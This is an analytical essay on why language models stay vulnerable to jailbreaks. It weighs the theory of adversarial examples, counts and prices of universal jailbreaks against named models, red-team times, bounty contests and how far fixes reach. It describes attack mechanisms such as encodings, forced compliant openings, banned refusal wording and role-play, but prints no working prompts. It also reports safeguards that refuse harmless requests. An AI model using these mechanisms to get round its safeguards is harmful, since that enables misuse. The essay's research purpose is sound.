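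The other cause is mismatched generalisation. A model learns from far more varied text in its initial training than in its safety training. It can therefore understand requests in unusual encodings or formats that the safety training never covered, and may fail to refuse them.

Wei and colleagues tested these ideas on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests based on the companies' own red-teaming. One attack, which dictated a compliant opening for the answer, worked on 22% of the requests to GPT-4. When they changed the opening to a neutral greeting, the rate fell to 6%. Another attack, which ruled out the usual wording of a refusal, worked on 25%, but on none when they reversed its rules. These comparisons suggest that the attacks worked because of the conflict between instructions and safety, not just because of the extra text.

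A comparison with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo supported the other cause. When requests were written in a particular encoding, GPT-4 gave harmful answers 34% of the time and GPT-3.5 Turbo only 3%, mostly because the weaker model could not understand them. GPT-4's greater ability had created a new way to attack it. But a popular role-play attack worked less often on GPT-4, succeeding on 75% of requests compared with 97% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

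If this explanation is right, new abilities bring new jailbreaks unless safety training expands to cover them. Wei and colleagues argued that making models larger would not solve either problem. But their evidence was indirect because they could not examine how the companies had trained the models. Those models are also now several generations old. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the two causes as a prominent hypothesis and the reasons for particular failures as not well enough understood.

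### How a few techniques make millions of jailbreaks

Attackers can combine techniques, and a combination may succeed where each technique fails alone. Against Claude v1.3, Wei and colleagues' encoding attack worked on 38% of requests, the ban on refusal wording worked on 16%, and the compliant opening worked on none. Even if no two attacks had worked on the same request, the three attacks would have covered only 54%. Combined into a single prompt, they worked on 66%, so some requests must have got a harmful answer only from the combined prompt.

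A developer could teach a model to resist every known technique separately and still leave it vulnerable to some combinations of them. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) uses such compound attacks as evidence for mismatched generalisation.

The number of possible combinations grows very quickly. Timm and colleagues assembled 67 primitives for their tests of current models:

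- 23 core strategies, each of which carries the harmful request
- 21 additions, such as a persona or an appeal to authority
- 17 ways of transforming the text, such as encodings
- 6 follow-up messages

An attacker who picks one core strategy, uses or omits each of the 21 additions, and applies at most one transformation has

23 × 2^21 × 18 ≈ 870 million

choices, even without the follow-ups. Not all of these make sense together. After excluding invalid combinations, Timm and colleagues still had more than 100 million variants, and rewording would multiply them further. Most may not work on a given model, which is why testers have to measure how many do.

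Whether this pool is sparse or dense depends on what counts as one jailbreak. Blocking one exact variant removes less than a hundred-millionth of the candidates, while blocking one core strategy wherever it appears removes about 4%. Blocking every variant that uses one particular addition removes half, but an attacker can leave out that addition and use the other half, which work as well as before. If nearly all the variants rely on competing objectives or mismatched generalisation, there may be only two mechanisms to fix, though each could be very hard to fix.

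Attackers seem to gain more from a jailbreak's mechanism than from the exact prompt. Timm and colleagues mostly adapted public jailbreaks instead of copying them, because they expected companies to have patched the widely shared prompts. They looked to public sources for mechanisms to use in new attacks.

The effect of patching also depends on whether each patch removes one variant or a weakness that many variants share. Suppose 100,000 of 100 million variants work as jailbreaks. If each needed its own patch, 1,000 patches would lengthen a random search by only about 1%. If all of them depended on one weakness that the developer could remove, a single patch would eliminate them.

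### Errors that are rare but always nearby

The theory of whether a developer could, in principle, remove every jailbreak began with image classifiers, programs that label what a picture shows. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Christian Szegedy and colleagues studied adversarial examples, images with changes too small for a person to notice that make a classifier give the wrong label. They suggested that such images have "extremely low probability" but are dense among ordinary ones, as the rational numbers are among the real numbers. This means that practically every ordinary image has adversarial images arbitrarily close to it.

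*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) illustrates the idea with a classifier that sorts numbers into positive and negative but gets every rational number wrong. A number drawn at random from the real line is almost certain to be irrational, so the classifier would pass any random test. Yet every number it classifies correctly has misclassified numbers arbitrarily close to it. The paper also objects that nobody had explained why a neural network would learn such a strange rule. Szegedy and colleagues had offered the idea only as a possible explanation and said they did not know how common these errors were.

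Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Spheres*, showed how errors can be both rare and close without such a strange rule. They trained a network to tell which of two spheres a point was on. The spheres were in 500 dimensions and had the same centre, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The network made no mistakes on 20 million random points, but when the researchers searched deliberately, they found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

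They proved that on this task the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where μ is the share of points on the inner sphere that the classifier gets wrong, n is the number of dimensions, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. In 500 dimensions, a classifier that gets 1% wrong has errors within about 0.10 of the average point. If the developer reduces the error rate ten-thousandfold, to one in a million, the distance only doubles, to 0.21. An enormous improvement in ordinary accuracy buys a small improvement in resistance to attack.

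The theorem assumes that the data are spread evenly over a sphere and that the classifier makes some errors. Errors were avoidable on this task, because a simpler kind of network, trained on enough data, learned the boundary perfectly and had no adversarial examples. When trained on only a million points, the same network had errors that a deliberate search could find, although 20 million random tests found none.

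### Conditions under which nobody can avoid them

*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) distinguishes limits that follow from a classifier's ordinary mistakes from limits that apply to every possible classifier. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved limits of the latter kind. For points on a sphere of radius 1, consider a class to which the classifier assigns no more than half the sphere. The chance that a random point from that class is either misclassified already or within distance ε of an error is at least

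1 − V√(π/8) · e^(−(n−1)ε²/2).

V measures how concentrated the class is. It is the density at the class's densest point divided by the density the class would have if it covered the sphere evenly. With 500 dimensions, a distance of 0.2 and an evenly spread class (V = 1), the formula gives 99.997%, so almost every point is vulnerable whichever classifier is used.

The result depends heavily on V. Once V reaches about 35,000, the formula gives a figure below zero and so guarantees nothing. A class spread evenly over one 35,000th of the sphere would be that concentrated. Real images are far from evenly spread, since neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, so the theorem may not rule out robust classifiers for them. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves a related result, that if a robust classifier exists, at least one class in the data must be concentrated.

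Shafahi and colleagues called the question of inevitability "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and how one measures a small change. They also compared classifiers for two sets of images with about 3,100 dimensions each. Those for CIFAR-10, a set of varied photographs, were much easier to fool than those for enlarged handwritten digits, so the complexity of the images seemed to matter more than the number of dimensions. The experiment did not test text, but language is also complex, and if the same holds there, language models may be hard to defend.

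Other work makes it look less likely that adversarial examples are inevitable. *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes idealised models that have none. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) notes that people seem to classify robustly with few errors, and proposes that robust classifiers may exist but take too much computation to learn. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), high-dimensional geometry alone probably does not explain practical adversarial examples.

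These theorems also fit jailbreaks imperfectly. They concern small changes to an input, whereas a jailbreaker can rewrite the whole prompt, provided it still gets the harmful answer. This helps the attacker, but developers can also let a model decline some inputs. Shafahi and colleagues mention this option for image classifiers, which could answer "don't know". An attacker could still push ordinary images into that category and make the classifier less useful. A chatbot can safely refuse a strange prompt, but a developer who relied on this too much would turn away people with unusual but harmless requests.

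### Can a prompt bring out anything a model might do?

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, studied language models directly. They treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well-behaved and one ill-behaved. Before any prompt, the ill-behaved source has a small weight α. Each sentence of a suitable prompt is more typical of the ill-behaved source, and on average multiplies the odds in its favour by e^β, where β measures how easy the two sources are to tell apart. After *s* sentences the odds are therefore about α · e^(βs), so the ill-behaved source takes over after roughly ln(1/α)/β sentences. Their theorem guarantees that a prompt of length

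(1/β)(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

can bring the model's average behaviour to within ε of the worst level that the theorem guarantees for the ill-behaved source.

If α is about one in 500 million, β is 10 and ε is 0.01, the formula gives 2.6, so three sentences are enough. If further training makes α a million times smaller, the attacker needs only about 1.4 more sentences. Generating 1,000 answers and choosing the best-behaved one adds about 0.7 sentences. By this reasoning, a developer can make bad behaviour very rare in ordinary use without making it hard to bring out on purpose.

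Wolf and colleagues checked this on the openly available Llama 2 13B Chat. They estimated that about three sentences would be enough, which roughly matched what they saw. Their estimate of β was about five times higher for the chat model than for the version without safety training. They conjectured that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out.

The theorem assumes that the ill-behaved source has some weight to begin with, stays ill-behaved after every possible prompt, and remains distinguishable however long the prompt grows. It also assumes that the attacker is allowed a long enough prompt. It covers only models whose parameters stay fixed while they answer and whose internal calculations are not steered by any method. In a conversation, the attacker needs more text to offset the model's own well-behaved replies.

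The experiments are less closely related to jailbreaks than the theorem is. They tested traits such as disagreeableness. Nobody can extract the two sources from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used a copy of the model trained to behave badly in place of one, and had that copy write the prompts. An attacker using this method would need a similar model, and someone who already has a model that gives weapon instructions has little need to jailbreak another. The theorem also concerns what a model tends to do, so it doesn't imply that a model knows how to make a weapon if its training left that out.

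### The limits of outside filters

If the model can't be made safe, a developer can put safety classifiers around it. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that this fails for some possible models. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but can only be solved by a long calculation that extra computers can't speed up. In the proof, an attacker locks a harmful request inside such a puzzle and hides the puzzle in the word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle and carry out the request, but a classifier that takes much less time than the model can't tell the prompt from a harmless one.

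The result assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that harmless prompts are varied enough to hide one, and that the filter is much faster than the model and has no access to its internal workings. It also requires a model built to look for the puzzle and follow the instructions inside it. Ball and colleagues concede that this model is contrived, so they have not shown that any existing chatbot has jailbreaks that a filter must miss. But they note that contrived attacks have become real before. In 2016, thieves took more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain by exploiting a type of flaw that people had considered a theoretical curiosity.

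A related theorem covers filters on the model's answers and holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model. But it assumes that neither the filter nor the model can check directly whether an answer is harmful. Ball and colleagues point out that where harm is easy to recognise, a filter is easy to build. Their example of a difficult case is a business plan that quietly excludes certain customers. Weapon instructions in plain language should be easier to catch.

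Wei and colleagues had already described a more practical weakness that needs no cryptography. If a request is encoded in a way that the main model can decode but the classifier can't, the classifier will miss it. They concluded that safeguards must be as sophisticated as the model they protect. Ball and colleagues also see a difficulty with this. They argue that if the filter is as capable as the model, the developer has to make the filter trustworthy too, and might as well use it instead of the model.

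Timm and colleagues recommend classifiers that read the model's internal signals, a defense their theorems don't rule out. They also recommend separate checks on the request, the model's reasoning and the answer.

### From existence to cost

Even if jailbreaks always exist, they may be too hard to find, as with Spring's unlimited supply of software flaws. Gilmer and colleagues note that there is no known efficient way to find the nearest error in general, and Shafahi and colleagues list this difficulty as one way a system could be safe in practice. But attackers don't need the nearest error, and Gilmer and colleagues found plenty of errors with a standard method that follows the classifier's gradients, which show how its output changes as the input changes.

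Additional safeguards can greatly increase the number of variants an attacker has to try. If one variant in 100 gets past the model's training and one in 100 gets past a classifier, only one in 10,000 gets past both, provided the two fail independently. But they may fail on the same variants, perhaps because both have trouble with the same encoding. If half the variants that get past the training also get past the classifier, the classifier only doubles the number an attacker has to try. David C also expects attackers to need several attempts to refine an attack, so a company that monitors for failed attempts may catch the attackers before they succeed.

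The most hopeful reply to the theory is that countless jailbreak variants may share a few mechanisms that developers can fix. Evidence from Claude v1.3 partly supports this. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play, and none of the role-play attacks worked on it, including one that worked on 75% of requests to GPT-4. But for each of the 32 requests, at least one other attack succeeded. The fix also made the model refuse a harmless test question when it came in a role-play prompt.

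Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation would be harder to remove than role-play. Wei and colleagues thought that fully resolving competing objectives might require developers to build human values into the initial training instead of adding them afterwards. Fixing mismatched generalisation would require safety training to keep up with everything the model learns to understand.

Some newer evidence suggests that many attacks share the same weak points. Timm and colleagues compared expert-assembled jailbreaks with random combinations of the same 67 primitives, on the two models that proved easiest to break. When ten pairings of model and subject were ranked by success rate, the two methods gave nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.93. They concluded that the experts were exploiting the same weaknesses more effectively, not discovering different ones. But the shared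 primitives make some agreement likely, and an attacker with a new primitive might find a weakness that neither method had reached.

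## How many jailbreaks can testers find in current models, and at what cost?

In July 2026, Timm and colleagues published a test of four leading models for the research nonprofit FAR.AI. They sampled from the more than 100 million variants that their 67 primitives make possible and counted how many worked. Unlike software companies' bounty records, their results include every failed attempt, so they allow a direct estimate of how common working jailbreaks are.

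### Counting universal jailbreaks

The testers were looking for universal jailbreaks, each a single technique that works on most of the harmful requests in a domain. The domains were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. A variant counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

Each domain had 72 requests, for a total of 360. Half asked for technical information with little legitimate use but stated no bad intent, and the other half had an obviously harmful purpose.

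A computer assembled 1,000 variants at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500. Both sets covered the 23 core strategies roughly evenly, so the red-teamer could not just refine one favourite. The red-teamer chose what to combine with each strategy but did not tailor the choices to any particular model.

Running all 1,500 variants on all 360 requests would take 540,000 attempts per model. To save money, Timm and colleagues first tested each variant on eight requests per domain and dropped any that failed on more than half. They tested the remaining variants on 24 new requests and applied the same rule. They then ran the variants that passed on the full 72, where each had to succeed on at least 54.

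The opening stage takes 60,000 attempts per model and discards few good jailbreaks. If each request succeeded or failed independently, a variant that works 75% of the time would have a 97% chance of passing this stage, compared with 11% for a variant that works 25% of the time.

| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random variants | Universal, of 500 expert variants |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
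| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between Grok and Gemini. The 95% range for random variants is about 5.0% to 8.0% for Grok and 1.1% to 2.8% for Gemini. Two slightly older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had no universal jailbreaks in either set, so the test can't show whether their successors are harder to break.

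The counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. Automated judges classified each answer as harmful or not. People checked 600 of these decisions and found that the judges had missed 23.6% of the harmful answers but wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the others. If the judges were equally likely to miss any harmful answer, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to get a measured success rate of 75%. The real effect is probably smaller, since judges are more likely to miss borderline answers than blatant ones.

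### What the densities imply

If the random variants are typical of a pool of 100 million, about 6.3 million universal jailbreaks work on Grok 4.5 and 1.8 million on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Someone testing variants at random would need an average of 16 tries to find one that works on Grok and 56 to find one that works on Gemini. Grok's developer would have to eliminate about 71% of the working variants to make it as resistant to random search as Gemini.

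No universal jailbreaks turned up in 1,000 random variants for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the density of such jailbreaks is about 0.3%, or 300,000 in the pool. At that density, an attacker would need to try about 333 variants on average to find one, only six times as many as for Gemini. The true density could also be zero, and the sample is too small to tell.

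The expert variants may give a tighter limit for Fable 5. Expert choice raised the density of working jailbreaks about 12-fold for Grok and 26-fold for Gemini. None of the 500 expert variants worked on Fable 5, which puts the density among expert variants below about 0.6%. If expert choice raised the density at least 12-fold there too, the density among random variants is below 0.05%, or fewer than about 50,000 in the pool. However, nobody knows whether expert choice helps as much against strong safeguards as against weak ones.

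The densities also depend on how Timm and colleagues built the pool. Suppose they had included one more optional addition that ruined every jailbreak it was part of. The pool would double, the number of working jailbreaks would stay the same, and the density would halve, although the model would be no safer. Something like this happened on a smaller scale. The random variants often included primitives that made no difference or lowered the success rate, and the red-teamer left these out. A density of 6.3% is useful for comparing models tested with the same pool, but it is a poor guide to how Grok would fare against another collection of techniques.

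Many of the 385 expert jailbreaks may work for the same few reasons, because the red-teamer relied on a small set of effective primitives and mostly exploited the same weak points as the random search. The expert jailbreaks were also more likely to work in three or more domains, whereas most of the random ones worked in only one. A weakness that allows jailbreaks in several domains is a better target for a fix, if the developer can identify it.

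### The price of a search

The simplest measure of cost is the average amount spent per universal jailbreak found. In Timm and colleagues' random search, this was $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which implies total spending of about $3,700 and $5,000, respectively.

Most attackers need only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimated what it would cost to find one and confirm that it works reliably. They imagined an attacker who goes through the variants in random order and tries each on eight requests. If it works on at least half, the attacker continues to 103 requests, and stops searching when a variant passes this longer test. A test of 103 requests has an 80% chance of recognising a jailbreak that works 85% of the time, and at most a 5% chance of accepting one that works only 75% of the time. The expected cost is

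c × (8 + 95s) × (V/W) × R,

where c is the average price of an attempt, s is the share of variants that pass the eight-request screen, V is the number of variants in the sample, and W is the number expected to pass both tests. R is a correction for near-duplicates.

Suppose, with invented figures, that each attempt costs 5 cents and a tenth of the variants pass the screen. The attacker makes an average of 17.5 attempts per variant, which cost about 88 cents. If 20 variants in 1,000 would pass both tests, the attacker has to try about 50 to find one, at a cost of about $44. Correcting for near-duplicates by a factor of 2 raises this to $88. Without the screen, the attacker would make 103 attempts per variant and spend $515, including the same correction.

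The correction uses the overlap between the jailbreaks' primitives. In the earlier example, ten jailbreaks that each shared half their primitives with every other counted as 1.8, so R would be 10/1.8, or 5.5. Timm and colleagues reason that a model is less exposed by ten copies of one idea than by ten different ideas.

The correction is doubtful as a description of the paper's imagined attacker. If 20 of 1,000 variants work, an attacker trying them in random order needs about 50 tries, whether the 20 are copies of each other or completely different. The correction makes more sense for the developer, because one patch might stop ten copies of the same idea, while ten different ideas might need ten patches. A model with a high R could therefore be easy to break today but much harder after a few fixes.

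The estimates for a single jailbreak, by domain, were:

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 |

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was over $14,200 in all five domains. This is a minimum, used when no variant worked. Timm and colleagues calculated it by replacing W, which would otherwise be close to zero, with the rule of three's upper limit of about 3. Grok has the same minimum in biology, so the figure reflects the size of the test more than the strength of any particular safeguard. A much larger test that still found nothing would give a much higher minimum.

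FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), contrasts the $58 for Grok with the $14,000 for the strongest models, but these numbers come from different calculations. For Grok's cyber domain, the average-spending method gives $24 and the formula gives $206. A like-for-like comparison in chemistry is $102 against at least $14,200, which is still a ratio of about 140.

All these prices cover only the fees for using the model, not the work of building FAR.AI's toolkit or the risk of getting caught. An attacker who sends thousands of requests about nerve agents may lose their account long before spending $14,200. The prices also don't depend on whether the harmful answers were correct, because the judges checked only whether they were detailed and relevant. Earlier research found that jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse, but Timm and colleagues cite newer work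 in which this effect disappears as models become more capable.

### Attacks that adapt to the model

Timm and colleagues tested only fixed attacks, which send the same prompts however the model replies. They deliberately excluded methods that repeatedly adjust an attack according to the results, which is the study's biggest omission. These methods cost much more per jailbreak attempt, but can be particularly effective against the strongest safeguards, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

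Whether testers find a universal jailbreak can depend on how they search. None of FAR.AI's 1,500 variants was a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. But the institute's researchers had earlier needed only six hours to develop one that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had given them, including multi-step agentic tasks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

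OpenAI updated the safeguards several times after the institute's test, so FAR.AI may have faced a stronger system. The institute could not verify how well the final version worked. Even so, finding nothing with a fixed list is weak evidence that a skilled team would also find nothing.

The institute also found universal cyber jailbreaks in the next model, GPT-5.6. It found them in every round of testing before release, some within hours, according to security vendor Penligent's summary of OpenAI's account. The jailbreaks kept working through long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits, and the jailbroken model seemed to perform as well as usual on public tests of these skills. OpenAI reproduced the reported attacks and took measures against them, but the institute expected further red-teaming to find similar ones. FAR.AI then tested GPT-5.6 Sol and found none.

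OpenAI also used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip, or about 80 years on a single chip, to run automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Even at a dollar an hour, this would have cost over 100 times as much as FAR.AI's random search of Gemini. But without the number of jailbreaks OpenAI found, we can't tell from the size of the search how rare they were.

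### Expert hours since 2024

The UK AI Security Institute, which has tested the safeguards of most leading developers, also has the longest record of how much effort it takes to find jailbreaks. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. The institute's testers needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the earlier system and more than seven hours on the later one, about 40 times as long. By the time the report was published, they had found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested.

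The 10 minutes and the seven hours measure different kinds of work. The testers found and applied a public jailbreak on the earlier system, but had to invent a new one on the later system. The time would have jumped like this if public jailbreaks had stopped working for any reason. A few fixes could cause such a jump, even if they removed only a tiny part of the pool of jailbreaks. The report also doesn't name the two systems or say whether the same company made them, so the comparison can't show what happens to one system as its developer patches it.

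The times also varied widely between systems available at about the same time. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the institute's team, mentioned about 30 minutes for one provider's latest model and five hours for another's. The team needed about five hours to jailbreak a single model on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. An average across models or subjects would therefore depend mostly on which ones the team tested.

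The 2026 figures don't continue the steep rise. GPT-5.5 took six hours, slightly less than the seven for the strongest system in the 2025 comparison, and some of the GPT-5.6 jailbreaks also took only hours. But the 2025 figure was for biology, while the 2026 tests were about cyberattacks, where developers find it harder to separate harmful requests from legitimate ones. The institute's testers had also become more skilled, and Davies said they came up with more sophisticated attacks every time defenders made progress. If the team worked twice as fast in 2026, six hours would represent as much searching as 12 hours did before.

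For newer models, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds, using attacks that draw on the company's public red-teaming competitions. In November 2026, the chance for requests about chemical weapons was 5.7% on Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need 12 tries on Gemini, or 50 on Astra, for an even chance of getting one harmful answer. One answer may be enough for an attacker with a single question. However, Gray Swan's percentages can't be compared with FAR.AI's, because one harmful answer is much easier to get than a technique that works on three-quarters of a domain.

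### Contests and bounties

Anthropic held two public tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, which are trained from written rules about what to allow and block. In the earlier test, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype. To win the full $15,000 prize, a participant had to find one jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, and nobody did. However, the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

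In February 2025 Anthropic put a more usable version online for a week, and 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four got through all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak and another with one that Anthropic considered borderline universal. Anthropic paid out $55,000, or about $15 per hour of testing. At $50 an hour, the testers' time would have been worth $185,000.

The counts are too small to show that the second version was weaker. Finding nothing in 3,000 hours is compatible with a rate as high as one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours, which is above the second contest's rate of one or two in 3,700 hours. In early 2026, Anthropic reported that about 1,700 hours of red-teaming had produced no universal jailbreak against an improved design, Constitutional Classifiers++. That result rules out only rates above about one per 570 hours, so it is weaker evidence of robustness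 than the original contest, although the new design took much less compute to run and refused very few harmless requests.

The contests also set a stricter standard than FAR.AI did. Suppose a jailbreak has an independent 80% chance of working on each request and is tried once per request. It would pass FAR.AI's 72-request test about 90% of the time, but it would get answers to all ten of Anthropic's questions only 11% of the time. Contestants could try again, which narrows the difference, but some jailbreaks that FAR.AI would have called universal could still have failed to win the prize.

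The thousands of hours spent in the contests are also hard to compare with the few hours at the institute, because some people find far more in an hour of searching than others do. Most contestants probably had much less experience than the institute's team, which attacks leading models full time and works with their developers. Davies said that the team had found and helped to fix a number of attacks on Constitutional Classifiers too.

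Anthropic opened another HackerOne programme in mid-2026 for people who find cyber jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5. Three weeks after the model's launch, Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for it. But users had no access for most of that time, because Anthropic had suspended the model on the fourth day in response to US export controls. The company expected people to find many minor jailbreaks and some that each unlock one specific harmful ability.

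### Why universal jailbreaks take longer to find

Universal jailbreaks in the best-defended models take more work to find than they did in 2024. This could be because developers have fixed enough reported jailbreaks that fewer remain. But developers may also have added safeguards that block jailbreaks nobody had found yet, and some tests may have used people or tools poorly suited to the task.

In the simple model, the average wait is 1/(rN) hours. Fixing known jailbreaks reduces N, the number left to find. A new layer of safeguards also reduces N, possibly by far more, without anyone having to discover the jailbreaks it removes. Less effective searchers have a lower r. We can estimate only the product of r and N from hours of effort, so we need comparisons in which most other things stay the same to tell these explanations apart.

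Davies reports that the same team, testing the same model, took about 30 times as long to find jailbreaks for biological misuse as for other harmful subjects. A difference in the team's general skill can't explain that. Davies attributes it to companies' investment in protecting a few subjects, through measures such as separate classifiers and extra training. Companies may also have fixed more of the biology jailbreaks that people reported, so the search could have taken longer partly because fewer were left to find.

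More capable models don't seem to automatically have better safeguards. In a competition the UK AI Security Institute ran with Gray Swan, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. The institute attributes the progress in biology safeguards to new safety training, extra monitoring and more effort to find and quickly fix universal jailbreaks. It doesn't estimate how much depletion, the effect of finding and fixing jailbreaks, contributed.

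One of Claude Fable 5's safeguards goes beyond fixing known jailbreaks. Anthropic set the model's cyber classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, with a wider margin than for any earlier model. The classifiers may therefore block even a previously unseen jailbreak if it makes a request look only slightly more innocent. Anthropic also doubled the number of people working on these safeguards in the month before launch. Part of the rise in attackers' effort comes from the stricter policy, which also makes Fable 5 turn away more legitimate users.

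The choice of searcher can matter as much as any of this. FAR.AI's red-teamer used the same primitives as the random search on the same models, but the share of successful variants was 12 times as high on one model and 26 times as high on Gemini. If a developer replaced an expert red team with a random search, universal jailbreaks in Gemini would seem 26 times rarer even if the model hadn't changed. The institute's figures probably understate the rise in difficulty because its team improved between tests. The true rise from 2024 to 2025 may have been more than 40-fold.

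Searching one model repeatedly would show depletion directly, and the rounds of testing on GPT-5.6 come closest to that. The institute found a universal jailbreak in every round, so the fixes had not used them up. But the fixes could still have made jailbreaks harder to find. If finding one took two hours in one round and 20 in a later one, the fixes would be working well. To check this, we would need the institute to publish the time for each round and OpenAI to say what else it had changed.

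The effect of fixing jailbreaks would be easier to measure in Grok 4.5, because its jailbreaks are common enough to count. FAR.AI gave developers an unredacted version of its results before publication. Grok's developer could block the 63 random jailbreaks, leave the model otherwise unchanged, and let FAR.AI draw another 1,000 variants. If each fix stopped only the exact variant it was made for, the new sample should again contain about 63 jailbreaks. A count below about 40 would be hard to explain by chance, and would mean that the fixes had also removed many jailbreaks nobody had reported. At FAR.AI's prices, the second search would cost about $3,700.

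## How far does a fix reach beyond the jailbreak it was made for?

If Grok's developer blocked the 63 jailbreaks from FAR.AI's random sample, the benefit would depend mostly on what else the fix stopped. It could stop:

- only the exact text that somebody reported
- rewordings of that text
- other jailbreaks that exploit the same mechanism, such as a request in a different encoding
- jailbreaks that exploit other mechanisms

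The fixes that researchers have measured usually work against rewordings and close variants of the reported jailbreak, but do little about unrelated ones. They reach further than a list of banned prompts, which an attacker can get round by changing a word. A fix that also worked against other mechanisms would remove jailbreaks that nobody had thought of yet.

### Training on imitations

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) ran the founding experiment on this question in *Rapid Response*. They doubted that anybody could soon build a model that resists every jailbreak, so they tested whether a developer could block a whole family of jailbreaks after seeing one example. They attacked GPT-4o and two smaller models with six published strategies. Each model was protected by a safety classifier that screened requests.

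For each strategy, a language model received one successful jailbreak and made 1,000 attempts to write imitations aimed at other harmful requests. Of the five defences built from these imitations, the best was to train the classifier further on the imitations, mixed with harmless requests.

After this training, attacks that used the same six strategies on new harmful requests succeeded 99.6% less often. Peng and colleagues also altered each strategy in a way the classifier had not seen, for instance by switching to another code or adding an extra instruction. The altered attacks succeeded 93.6% less often than before the training, so an attacker trying them at random would need about 16 times as many attempts, compared with about 250 times as many for the unaltered ones.

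When the researchers trained the classifier on the observed examples alone, 12% of attacks still succeeded across the two tests, but with the full set of imitations only about 1.3% did. A filter that looked for patterns in the text also worked well against the original strategies, but lost much more of its effect than the classifier did when the strategies changed.

These results don't show what would happen with a seventh strategy, because the classifier had seen an example of each of the six. Peng and colleagues also warn that attackers who know how the defence works might design jailbreaks to exploit its weaknesses.

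In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested how well a classifier keeps catching jailbreaks as new ones appear. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. A classifier trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later. It still caught most of the later jailbreaks, so most of them must have resembled the earlier ones. When the researchers retrained it every week on its own labels, it missed 0.3% over the whole period.

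However, self-training worked only because the jailbreaks changed slowly. Completely new kinds, such as strings of characters generated by an automated search, could still get past. Piet and colleagues also took many of the jailbreaks from a public website, sampling them in proportion to users' votes, so a new jailbreak that only a few people knew about would hardly have affected the results.

### From one mechanism to another

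To find out whether a fix also works against attacks that use other mechanisms, a developer has to test it on attacks they haven't fixed yet. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports such results for a safety classifier sold by Sangfor, a Chinese security company. The paper describes six updates made between April and June 2026, each for a different threat. Three of the threats were jailbreak techniques: rewriting requests in classical Chinese, role-play, and expressing requests in mathematical symbols. The other three were harmful subjects that the classifier had not learned to recognise.

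The researchers scored every version on all six threats, using examples from customers' traffic. For the jailbreak techniques, they also used attacks reproduced from published research. Their score, called F1, runs from 0 to 100 and falls both when the classifier misses harmful requests and when it blocks harmless ones. The first update, for classical Chinese, changed the scores as follows:

| Test | Before | After |
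|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese, customer traffic | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| Classical Chinese, published attack | 74.8 | 94.0 |
| Role-play, customer traffic | 84.1 | 86.8 |
| Role-play, published attack | 82.2 | 85.5 |
| Mathematical symbols, customer traffic | 58.0 | 57.4 |
| Mathematical symbols, published attack | 71.5 | 78.2 |

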